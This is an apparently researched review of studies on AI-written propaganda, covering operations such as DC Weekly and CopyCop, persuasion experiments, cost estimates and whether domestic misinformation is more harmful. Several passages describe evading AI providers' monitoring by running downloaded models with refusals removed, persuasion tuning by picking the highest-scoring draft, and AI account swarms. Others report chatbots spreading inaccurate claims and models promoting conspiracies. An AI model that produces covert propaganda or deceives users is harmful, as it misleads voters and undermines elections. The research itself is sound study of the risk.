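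Wack and colleagues also tried to measure the range of topics. They used a statistical model to estimate each article's mix of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of that mix, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as an article covers more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. However, this average measures variety within articles, not across the whole site, so the wider set of sources is better evidence that DC Weekly had broadened its coverage.

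A separate program scored each article from 0 to 1 on whether it mentioned particular subjects. Between June and October, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, soon after the switch, but the scores for guns and crime still rose when Wack and colleagues adjusted for articles about Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators had wanted this change or it was a by-product of using AI.

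The researchers also surveyed 880 American adults, using ten randomly chosen articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch to AI and ten from after it. Respondents found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, small enough to be due to chance. The articles did not become significantly less persuasive either. The operators therefore seem to have gained volume and variety without a noticeable loss of quality, although the comparison covers only one subject on one site, and other things may have changed there in September 2023. The study does not show how many real people read the extra articles.

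### Unreviewed text from private machines

Review is the largest cost in the table for 2026, but some operators apparently skip it. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets between December 2024 and December 2025. The sites belonged to CopyCop, a network that spreads material for the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516.

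Traces of the generation process appeared in 238 articles, or 9 per cent, across 50 of the 84 sites. Of these articles, 115 included the model's comments on its task, 81 included a claimed identity, such as an expert with thirty years' experience, and 42 included stray English. One article ended with the model's checklist of ten instructions, including to condemn Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky, to speak well of Vladimir Putin and to leave out the names of other media.

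Linvill and Warren had estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of DC Weekly's stories contained a slip. Their figure isn't strictly comparable with that of Icard and colleagues, who used an AI model to find the traces and did not check its accuracy against human readers. But any editor who read the article to the end would have deleted a ten-point checklist. The articles themselves also showed a lack of care. Nearly 10 per cent shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 per cent in a matched collection from the French newspaper group Ouest-France. The articles also contained about a third as many quotations as those from Ouest-France.

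Icard and colleagues then tried to identify the model. Insikt Group, a team of security researchers, had already attributed the texts to Llama 3, a family of models from Meta that anyone can download. In two of the three models it suspected, other developers had removed the tendency to refuse requests.

The test relies on the observation that language models usually make fewer changes when rewriting text that a model wrote. Seven models rewrote articles from both collections, and the researchers counted the single-character edits. All three Llama models changed the propaganda less than the Ouest-France articles, as Insikt Group's theory predicted. So did two models from the Mistral family, which nobody had suspected, and the difference was largest for Mistral itself. Of the other two models, one showed the opposite pattern and one showed no clear difference.

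The result is consistent with Llama 3 but doesn't rule out other models. The two collections also differ in style and purpose, which may affect how much a model edits them. The case that a machine wrote the articles is much stronger, because the leaked instructions are direct evidence.

If the operators did run downloaded models on their own computers, no AI company could have closed their accounts. Musser had modelled this possibility. A company that hosts a model can watch for abuse and ban customers, and propagandists lose working time when they are banned. If their only alternative were to write by hand, the company could deter them completely by detecting about 4 per cent of the model's outputs. If they could switch to a downloadable model that was only slightly worse, monitoring would add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, however good the detection.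 Musser estimates that training their own model would save operators money only after some 410 million posts, so they have little reason to do it. Many still use ChatGPT or Claude, perhaps because convenience matters more to them than the risk of a ban.

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether models that run on an ordinary high-end computer could produce propaganda. Four small models each played eight political personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right commenter, and replied to 180 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The models never refused in 11,520 replies. Another program rated how well the replies matched the persona's style, tone and politics, and every model's median rating was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. When the models had to answer a counter-argument, their far-left and far-right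 personas became more extreme. The share of strongly ideological replies rose from 42–64 per cent to 69–85 per cent, depending on the model.

These ratings may be unreliable, because the judge was one of the four models under test and no human scored the replies. Olejnik also did not measure whether the replies persuaded anyone. The experiment does show that one person with a good computer can maintain several partisan personas without a company's permission and have software review the replies. Olejnik adds that these personas are more consistent than real people, which might help investigators detect them.

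### Translation, tailoring and images

AI makes good translation cheaper, which mostly helps foreign operators, since domestic ones already write in their readers' language. Musser notes that stilted language and badly translated idioms often gave operators away, and that some countries' propagandists made such mistakes much more often than others. Language models make far fewer. DC Weekly could draw on Russian state media as well as English sources, and the French advertising firm that Anthropic caught published in about twenty languages. Errors still get through when nobody checks the text, as in CopyCop's phrase "But may be que".

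AI also reduces the work of adapting a text to an audience. Instructions that leaked from DC Weekly called for articles that favoured Republicans and took a cynical view of NATO, and CopyCop used a checklist to adapt material to French politics in the same way. The operators could reuse one set of instructions for thousands of articles that a human editor would have had to rework one by one. Whether readers find a tailored message more convincing is a separate question.

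AI-generated images have become cheap to make and hard to recognise. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults correctly identify images from models released since 2025 only 54 per cent of the time, close to guessing, compared with 71 per cent for early versions of the image generator Midjourney. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes how an operation called Overload has used such tools to produce much more material.

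Cheap tools don't automatically change what operators do. Musser points out that in the 2010s some analysts expected a wave of Russian deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos or images of real people). Few appeared for years, although the technology existed, and AI images became common in disinformation only when the tools became easy to use. The Cartier operation still filmed a real young woman in 2023.

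Attention to deepfakes may also have distorted expectations about AI propaganda. Daepp (2025) and eight co-authors interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, as well as influencers, political consultants and advertisers who create AI content in India. They concluded that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main way it had an effect. Much of the material was obviously artificial or promoted a politician instead of attacking one. A heroic cartoon of a candidate can serve as propaganda even if every viewer knows it was made with AI.

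### Planning and running accounts

AI can help operators decide what to publish. Leaked text from DC Weekly shows that a model scored possible source articles for importance and gave reasons. One report on alleged abuses at the US tax authority scored 75, and the operators presumably chose the articles with the highest scores. This saves reading time, but nobody has compared the model's choices with an experienced propagandist's. Operators can also plan without such help, as the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to assist.

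C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation detection firm Alethea, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has lowered costs enough for many more firms to sell influence operations. A small agency can now fill seventy news sites, as the French firm did, without hiring a newsroom for each. Organisations that already employ large teams may change more slowly. Musser suggests that a bureaucracy that rewards departments for the size of their staff might even avoid AI because it saves labour.

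Models can write biographies for fake accounts and keep up their conversations, but the accounts last only as long as the platform tolerates them. Researchers quoted in the Reader Supported News article on Operation Overload pointed out that Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, had suspended 65 per cent of the operation's fake accounts, while X had taken minimal action. An account that lasts a year costs much less per post than one that lasts a day, so a platform's policing affects an operation's costs more than the price of a model does. DC Weekly's operators faced a similar problem with websites. After the site was exposed, they quickly created several near-identical replacements, but these still had to find readers.

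### Whether distribution will also become cheap

Some researchers expect AI to solve the distribution problem as well. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues argued this in a 2026 paper in *Science* about malicious AI swarms, groups of AI-controlled accounts that work together with little human supervision.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong et al., 2026), which Schroeder co-wrote, explains why swarms might succeed where older methods failed. Conventional bots were cheap but repetitive and bad at conversation. Human operators were more convincing but slow and expensive, and a few people could not pass for a crowd for long. A language model with a memory and a social media account can keep up one identity for months. A thousand of them can write in different voices, join discussions at different times and adjust to the responses they get. To an outsider, this might look like a popular opinion forming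 by itself.

If that works, distribution would become cheaper. Platforms would have less repeated text and synchronised posting to detect, so accounts would last longer. The accounts could also gain followers through ordinary conversation, which has always taken human time. One person could then reach audiences that used to require an office full of staff.

The evidence so far is theoretical. In 2025, Olejnik described the swarm argument as a conceptual model of the risk without measurements. *IO Factory* simulates up to 100,000 artificial agents and does not claim to estimate persuasion in the real world. Its design illustrates the difficulty that operators face. A post can change a simulated citizen's opinion only after the platform's feed or search has shown it to that citizen, and the swarm does not control the platform.

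Real operations give more reason for doubt. None of the five that OpenAI exposed in 2024 rose above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, and the Cartier story spread widely only after a real influencer shared it. Operation Overload emails its own fabrications to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate. This suggests that its operators lack a large audience of their own and want to reach the people who read fact-checks.

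This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful swarm would be hard to tell from ordinary users and investigators may have missed it. The closest known case may be the Iranian exile campaign, but its AI-assisted account imitated a real activist and talked to his existing contacts, so it did not have to win their trust from scratch. AI is known to make propaganda cheaper to write, but cheaper distribution remains a plausible forecast until someone documents AI accounts that build a large following of real people on their own.

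Cheap content is most useful to people who already have an audience. A ruling party has members, friendly broadcasters and politicians whom journalists quote. It can also ask supporters to post AI-written messages from their own accounts, which Olejnik and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda". Platforms will find this hard to police because the accounts belong to real people. A foreign government can use its state broadcasters or pay local influencers, but it usually has to build or buy the access that a domestic party gets from its own supporters. AI has made it much easier for foreign operators to write in the local language, but they still have most of their disadvantage in distribution.

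## How far AI-written messages change minds

Cheap propaganda helps its sender only if it changes some readers' minds. In experiments, AI could write propaganda nearly as convincing as a human's in 2021, and chatbots are now more persuasive than trained human persuaders in written conversation. It is much less clear how many real voters they could persuade, because the participants in these experiments had agreed to pay attention.

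### GPT-3 against real propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran the experiment for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. They collected six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably state-aligned, from Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate, and had it write three new versions.

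The researchers also summed up each original in one sentence, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Each of 8,221 American adults read articles on two of the topics and then said whether they agreed with those sentences. Their answers on the other four topics, which they had not read about, served as the comparison.

| What respondents read | Agreed with the claim | Persuasion effect (points) | Share of the originals' effect |
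|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | 100% |
| All 18 GPT-3 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 | 83% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% | 21.2 | 92% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 | 96% |
| Edited prompts, best of three articles | 52.7% | 28.3 | 123% |

Unedited GPT-3 articles had 83 per cent of the effect of human-written ones (19.1 / 23.0). A few bad articles caused most of the shortfall. Two of the eighteen lacked the intended claim, and after a person removed them, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Correcting the English in the prompts helped about as much.

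The last row of the table overstates how persuasive the AI's articles were. Goldstein and colleagues chose the best article on each topic based on respondents' answers, which a propagandist could do only by running a similar test. The highest of three survey results is also partly due to luck.

The experiment is good evidence that AI text can nearly match human propaganda, but its 23-point effect, though large, doesn't reliably show how far either would move opinion outside a survey. The claims were mostly about subjects on which few Americans have firm opinions, such as sanctions and Syrian oil, and respondents answered right after reading, without hearing the other side. Wack and colleagues also found AI-written and human-written articles about equally persuasive when they studied a working operation, DC Weekly.

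Larger models did not make single messages much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 720 messages from 24 models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* and found that each increase in size added less persuasive effect than the one before. Gains were larger when models held conversations with people.

### Persuasion by conversation

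*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science*, reports the largest experiment so far. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

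These effects are not directly comparable with Goldstein's. A ten-point shift here means that the average rating rose by ten points, for example from 40 to 50, not that one person in ten changed sides.

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive than its written message, which implies effects of roughly 10 points for conversation and 7 for the message. For GPT-4.5, conversation was 52 per cent more persuasive.

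Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what made some chatbots more persuasive than others:

| What changed | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training (further training by its developers) | 3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion, on downloadable models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
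| Information about the person | 0.4 |

For the persuasion training in the third row, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Operators who run such a model on their own computers, as those behind CopyCop apparently did, could use the same technique without any AI company's consent.

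Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, contrary to the common fear that AI will find the one argument that works on each voter. The researchers tried giving the models people's own explanations of their views, and training them on details such as age and party, but no method added more than one point. Tailoring may still help operators in other ways, such as getting a post into a group that would ignore a generic one.

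Chatbots persuaded people mainly through factual claims. The more checkable claims a chatbot made, the more it persuaded, by about 0.3 points per claim. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less persuasive than plain evidence. But instructing chatbots to use facts also made their claims less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under others. In the most persuasive combination of settings, which the researchers estimated would move people by 15.9 points, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

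The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A propagandist who only wants to win people over therefore has little reason to lie or to correct a chatbot's errors.

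Opinions about presidential candidates were harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and assigned each a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate, and the chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed personality.

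Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They also tested whether chatbots could change minds about a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Opinions there shifted by double digits, probably because fewer voters had a settled view or a party line to follow. In all three countries, chatbots made more false claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, although they had been told to stick to the facts.

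### Chatbots against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policy issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

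The debaters moved people by 8.3 points on average, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary survey workers by 4.7. AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the AI average once the researchers had allowed for chance. The debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and reading what it would have written in their place, but they did not improve significantly.

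AI lost its persuasive advantage over coached debaters when researchers limited it to human speed and length. It normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims in a conversation instead of 37, and tied with the debaters. Social media posts are also short. A fake account that spreads propaganda through two-sentence replies can't make 37 claims, so it probably persuades no better than a competent human would.

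Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

Models of the same generation can differ considerably in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models in November 2025 with 6,157 participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least on both issues tested. On the minimum wage, Grok's effect was about two-thirds of Claude's.

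AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which British adults talked with a chatbot for about seven minutes and could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Arguing from facts was the best method for changing attitudes but the least effective of eight methods for getting signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Propaganda can therefore succeed without changing minds if it gets sympathisers to do something they would otherwise have put off.

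### False beliefs and corrections

Most of these experiments used ordinary policy questions with respectable arguments on both sides. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied misinformation in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The models shifted belief substantially in either direction, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People trusted the AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy.

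Other results were more reassuring. A later correction undid the effect of conversations promoting a conspiracy, and conversations arguing against one produced more of the large changes of mind. An instruction to say only accurate things made the models much less able to mislead people, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies. Both of these safeguards depend on whoever runs the model. Corrections can work without that operator's cooperation, but they have to reach the people who were misled.

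### Labels that say a machine wrote it

Several governments have proposed or passed laws requiring labels on AI-generated content, partly in the hope that readers will be more careful with it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels reduce persuasion in a study of 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

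Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Messages labelled as AI-written raised support by 1.0 point less than those labelled as human-written, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more. The difference between the AI label and no label, which is how human writing would normally appear under such a law, was 0.1 points. Participants had noticed the labels, and almost 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it. Older participants, however, responded less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

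The policies were obscure and uncontroversial, the researchers had corrected any factual errors, and the label described the AI as an expert. A bare "AI-generated" label on an angry post about immigration might have a different effect. However, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that on immigration, too, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or pretended to be human.

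Readers can't tell from a label saying that AI wrote a message who is using the AI. Goldstein and colleagues told their respondents only afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources, so their figures can't show whether labeling the articles "from the Iranian government" would have made a difference.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues also tried to work out what it would cost to persuade people with a chatbot outside a survey. A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and most studies measure only acceptance. The calculation is simple:

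cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of those reached who change their view

They took the second figure from their own experiment with 5,198 Americans on whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. A chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 points at first, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. The researchers did not measure votes, so a "persuaded voter" is someone who changes their view of a policy and keeps the new view for a month.

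To find the cost of reaching people, the researchers spent $199.74 advertising on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. Offering people a dollar to take part reduced this to $2.64, and recruiting from a paid survey panel cost $2.39 per conversation. At 0.05 persuaded voters per conversation, these figures come to $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter.

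For comparison they used YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, which campaign professionals reported cost $50 per thousand views in 2024, or five cents a view. Because people half-watch advertisements, they asked twelve experts how much of a survey effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14 per cent, but they used the lowest, 1 per cent, which gives $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100. They made no such reduction for the chatbot.

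The widely quoted result, that chatbots persuade for $48 to $74 and advertisements for $100, depends almost entirely on this choice. The next table applies each discount to both methods:

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Full survey effect | 14% of it | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $1 | $7 | $100 |
| Chatbot, survey panel | $2.39 | $48 | $341 | $4,780 |
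| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 | $5,280 |
| Chatbot, Meta users unpaid | $3.68 | $74 | $526 | $7,360 |

Applying the same discount to both makes the chatbot about 48 to 74 times as expensive as the advertisement. That discount is probably too large for the chatbot, since people typing replies are more attentive than people waiting for a video to start. But at the experts' median figure, an advertisement costs $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot costs more than that even if its effect is as large as in the survey. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and describe the exercise as a way to set bounds.

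They also doubted that a campaign could buy enough conversations. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid offer on Meta, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million Americans would persuade 57,000 voters. None of these prices applies directly to a covert operation, which may reach people through fake accounts instead of advertising.

### From a survey to an election

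Research on conventional advertising suggests that surveys can exaggerate how much a message changes votes. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues found a chatbot and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds about equally persuasive. But Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. If advertisements that match a chatbot in a survey hardly change votes in an election, the chatbot's survey result doesn't predict votes either.

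Part of the gap is time. All the follow-up studies found that effects shrank, though not to nothing:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, candidates | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | One month | 36 to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | Five weeks | About 5 of 13 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters and AI | Five to ten months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |

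The last row covers the longest period and still favours AI, because the human persuaders' effect had shrunk to 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero. A campaign could respond to this fading by talking to people in the final week or by repeating its message, but it is hard to test whether the effects of repeated messages add up. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video can last up to a week, but calculated that a test of repeated exposure would need an unrealistic number of participants.

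Voters in a campaign also hear from the other side. Lin's chatbots were persuasive when arguing for either Harris or Trump, so if both parties used them equally well, much of the effect would cancel out. A party would gain most if its opponents had nothing comparable or if nobody else was discussing the issue.

How far AI-written messages change minds depends most on whether people are paying attention to the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants an everyday chatbot for eight weeks that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, and some of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion shifted answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy by 1 percentage point,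 while the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

This is the best test so far of what happens when people use AI for their own purposes. It suggests that forced attention accounts for most of the effect in surveys, but it covers only one policy. People who ask a chatbot how to vote raise the subject themselves, and *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions of Americans now look to AI for election information. This gives more influence to the companies that run the chatbots than to a propagandist, who would first have to affect what those chatbots say.

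Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms could not make voters read or answer their messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that experimented with AI text messages, in some cases to persuade voters. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that one campaign got replies from only 1.7 per cent of the people it targeted. If that campaign had texted 100,000 voters, and all 1,700 who replied had gone on to have a full conversation with the 5-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues measured, it would have persuaded 85 people.

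Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because many things affect an election and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

### The sceptics and the case for conversation

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention or changing a view they already hold. He had earlier written *Don't Panic (Yet)*, on generative AI and elections, with Sacha Altay. The two also wrote a paper with Hugo Mercier whose title, as listed by MyPodcastData's *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast*, describes fears about AI and misinformation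 as overblown.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* expresses total influence as the effect per person multiplied by the number of people reached. Reach varies far more than persuasiveness. A well-written post may be twice as convincing as a bad one, but one post can easily have ten thousand times as many readers as another.

The sceptics' evidence comes from posts and advertisements, and the usual reply is that AI can now hold a conversation with each voter. The evidence that conversation is more persuasive is mixed. The 41 and 52 per cent advantages over a written message support it, as do the effects still measurable months later. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than one generic message on controversial American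 issues, and Chen's chatbot did no better than a short advertisement. Even if a conversation is 50 per cent more persuasive than a post, that makes up for only a small loss of reach, and far fewer people will sit through a conversation than will see a post.

Conversation may matter most when the target already trusts the fake persona. In almost all these experiments, people talked to a stranger or a machine, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. The Iranian exile campaign tried to exploit this by using an AI-assisted account to write to a real activist's contacts in his style. Such an operation would reach few people, but it would avoid the difficulty of getting people's attention, which defeats most AI persuasion.

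## The argument that domestic misinformation does more damage

Domestic speakers are more likely than foreign ones to have a large and loyal audience, which is an advantage if getting attention is the main obstacle to persuasion. The argument that domestic misinformation does more damage than foreign misinformation begins with this advantage.

### The premises

1. People give more credence and standing to sources they see as part of their own political community.
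2. Domestic speakers already have large audiences.
3. The more people a false claim reaches and convinces, the more harm it does.
4. Domestic misinformation is harder to remove or answer.

If all four claims are true, domestic misinformation does more damage than foreign misinformation. The claims describe what usually happens, so they allow exceptions. The retired teacher who misread the dam's planning documents is a domestic source but reaches only a few neighbours, while a Russian state broadcaster can reach millions of people abroad. People can also grant a source credence but not standing, or the reverse. A voter may accept a foreign newspaper's figures but resent its advice on how to vote, or may think that a local politician lies but has every right to speak.

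AI adds a further premise to the argument, that when content is easy to produce, audience and legitimacy are scarce, which favours whoever already has them. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had increased the speed and scale of influence campaigns, although the quality of the material remained low. It is less clear who benefits. In *Political Disinformation and AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) wrote that American cybersecurity agencies expected "domestic actors" to join Russia, China and Iran in interfering in the 2024 election, and he attributed this to falling costs. But he thought lower costs would bring in more foreign governments too.

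*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposing effects that AI could have on legitimacy. If machine-written posts flood social media, users and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which would concentrate attention on politicians and celebrities. But AI swarms might also fake agreement among ordinary people, whose opinions others tend to follow, and so give a foreign operator some of the legitimacy it lacks.

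### What counts as damage

Damage can mean false belief, harmful action or lost trust in institutions. False belief is the easiest to measure, because survey experiments can detect it.

A claim can do harm even if very few of the people who believe it act on it, whether by committing violence, refusing a useful vaccine or giving money to a fraudulent cause. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the political scientist Janjira Sombatpoonsiri describes online rumours before Indonesia's 2024 election that accused Rohingya refugees of taking advantage of local communities. In December 2023 a mob attacked a refugee shelter in Aceh province. A rumour that only made a million people slightly more hostile would look worse in a survey but do less harm to the people in the shelter.

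Lost trust is the hardest harm to attribute to misinformation, because people also lose trust for good reasons. Gavin Wilde's *From Panic to Policy* (2024) cites a survey of 22 democracies which found that trust in institutions depends on access to policymaking, politicians' responsiveness and perceived corruption. A decline in trust should count as damage from misinformation only to the extent that false or misleading claims caused it.

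An openly foreign source can damage trust because it is foreign. Before the 2018 US midterms, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, put up a website that was easy to trace to it. Olga Belogolova, who investigated Russian operations at Facebook, recalls in *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts* (Hendrix, 2024) that the site told Americans they were powerless to stop interference. Such a message can work on readers who know it is Russian, provided they believe that Russia can interfere at will.

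Potential harm should be treated separately from harm that has happened. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examines 112 fact checks by the charity Full Fact and considers both, along with how severe the effects could be and how long they could last. Considering potential harm is useful for monitoring risks, but almost any false claim could lead to something terrible, so a comparison of domestic and foreign misinformation should rest on documented harm.

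### Per message and in total

The conclusion could mean that domestic misinformation does more damage per message or that it does more damage in total. On the first reading, a claim does more harm when it comes from a domestic source than when it reaches the same number of people from a foreign one. On the second, all of a country's domestic misinformation does more harm than all the foreign misinformation that reaches it.

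Suppose a false rumour spreads that the foundations of the planned dam have cracked. A party leader repeats it on the evening news, while a foreign network posts it only in farmers' groups whose members already distrust the engineers. In each case, the number of new believers is the number of people reached multiplied by the share of them persuaded, and some of those believers go on to vandalise the building site.

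| | Party leader | Foreign network |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 6,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Persuasion effect | 1 point | 4 points |
| New believers | 60,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of new believers who join in the vandalism | 0.1% | 5% |
| New vandals | 60 | 100 |

The foreign message persuades 4% of the people it reaches, four times the party leader's rate, but the party leader creates 60,000 believers, thirty times as many as the foreign network. To match that at the same rate, the network would have to reach 1.5 million people (60,000 / 0.04). The network still produces more vandals, because it found people who were ready to act. Which of the two does more damage therefore depends on whether damage means false belief or harmful action.

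Domestic misinformation can also do more total damage simply because there is more of it. Suppose 99 of every 100 misleading political messages in a country are domestic, and each foreign one does fifty times as much harm as a domestic one. The domestic messages still do almost twice as much damage overall, 99 units against 50. Most political talk in most countries is domestic, so the claim about totals is easier to defend, but a government can't use it to work out where more spending would prevent the most harm.

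### Who makes the argument

Brooking and Shapiro, who had studied social media manipulation since 2016, argued within days of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 that domestic misinformation had done more damage than foreign interference. Their Atlantic article, reprinted by Defense One as *Americans Were Worried About the Wrong Threat* (2021), recalls that 75 per cent of Americans had worried about foreign interference before the 2020 election. There was no foreign operation that could have changed the result. Instead, politicians, profit-seeking media and promoters of conspiracy theories at home persuaded many people that the election was fraudulent. Donald Trump used that claim to raise more than $200 million from supporters.

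Brooking and Shapiro base their argument on the reach of domestic speakers and the harm that followed, and hardly mention whether people trust compatriots more than foreigners. They blame polarisation, mutual distrust and the disappearance of local newspapers, which in their view let falsehoods spread whether the accounts behind them are foreign or domestic. Their case is strong for harmful action in one country, but it may understate what foreign operators could have done. As Wilde notes, US Cyber Command reportedly disrupted a Russian troll farm before the 2018 midterms, and intelligence agencies publicly warned voters about Russian efforts in 2020. Foreign operations may have done little damage partly because the government was working to prevent it.

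Wilde, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, reaches a similar view from doubts about whether propaganda works in general. Scholars have not agreed on whether foreign propaganda works, and people ignore most attempts to influence them. Wilde adds that domestic politicians and media figures have been among the biggest spreaders of false claims about the integrity of US elections, and that foreign actors make a convenient scapegoat for domestic problems. Belogolova saw a similar pattern at Facebook, where policymakers and others kept reporting suspected Russian campaigns, most of which turned out to be Americans talking to one another.

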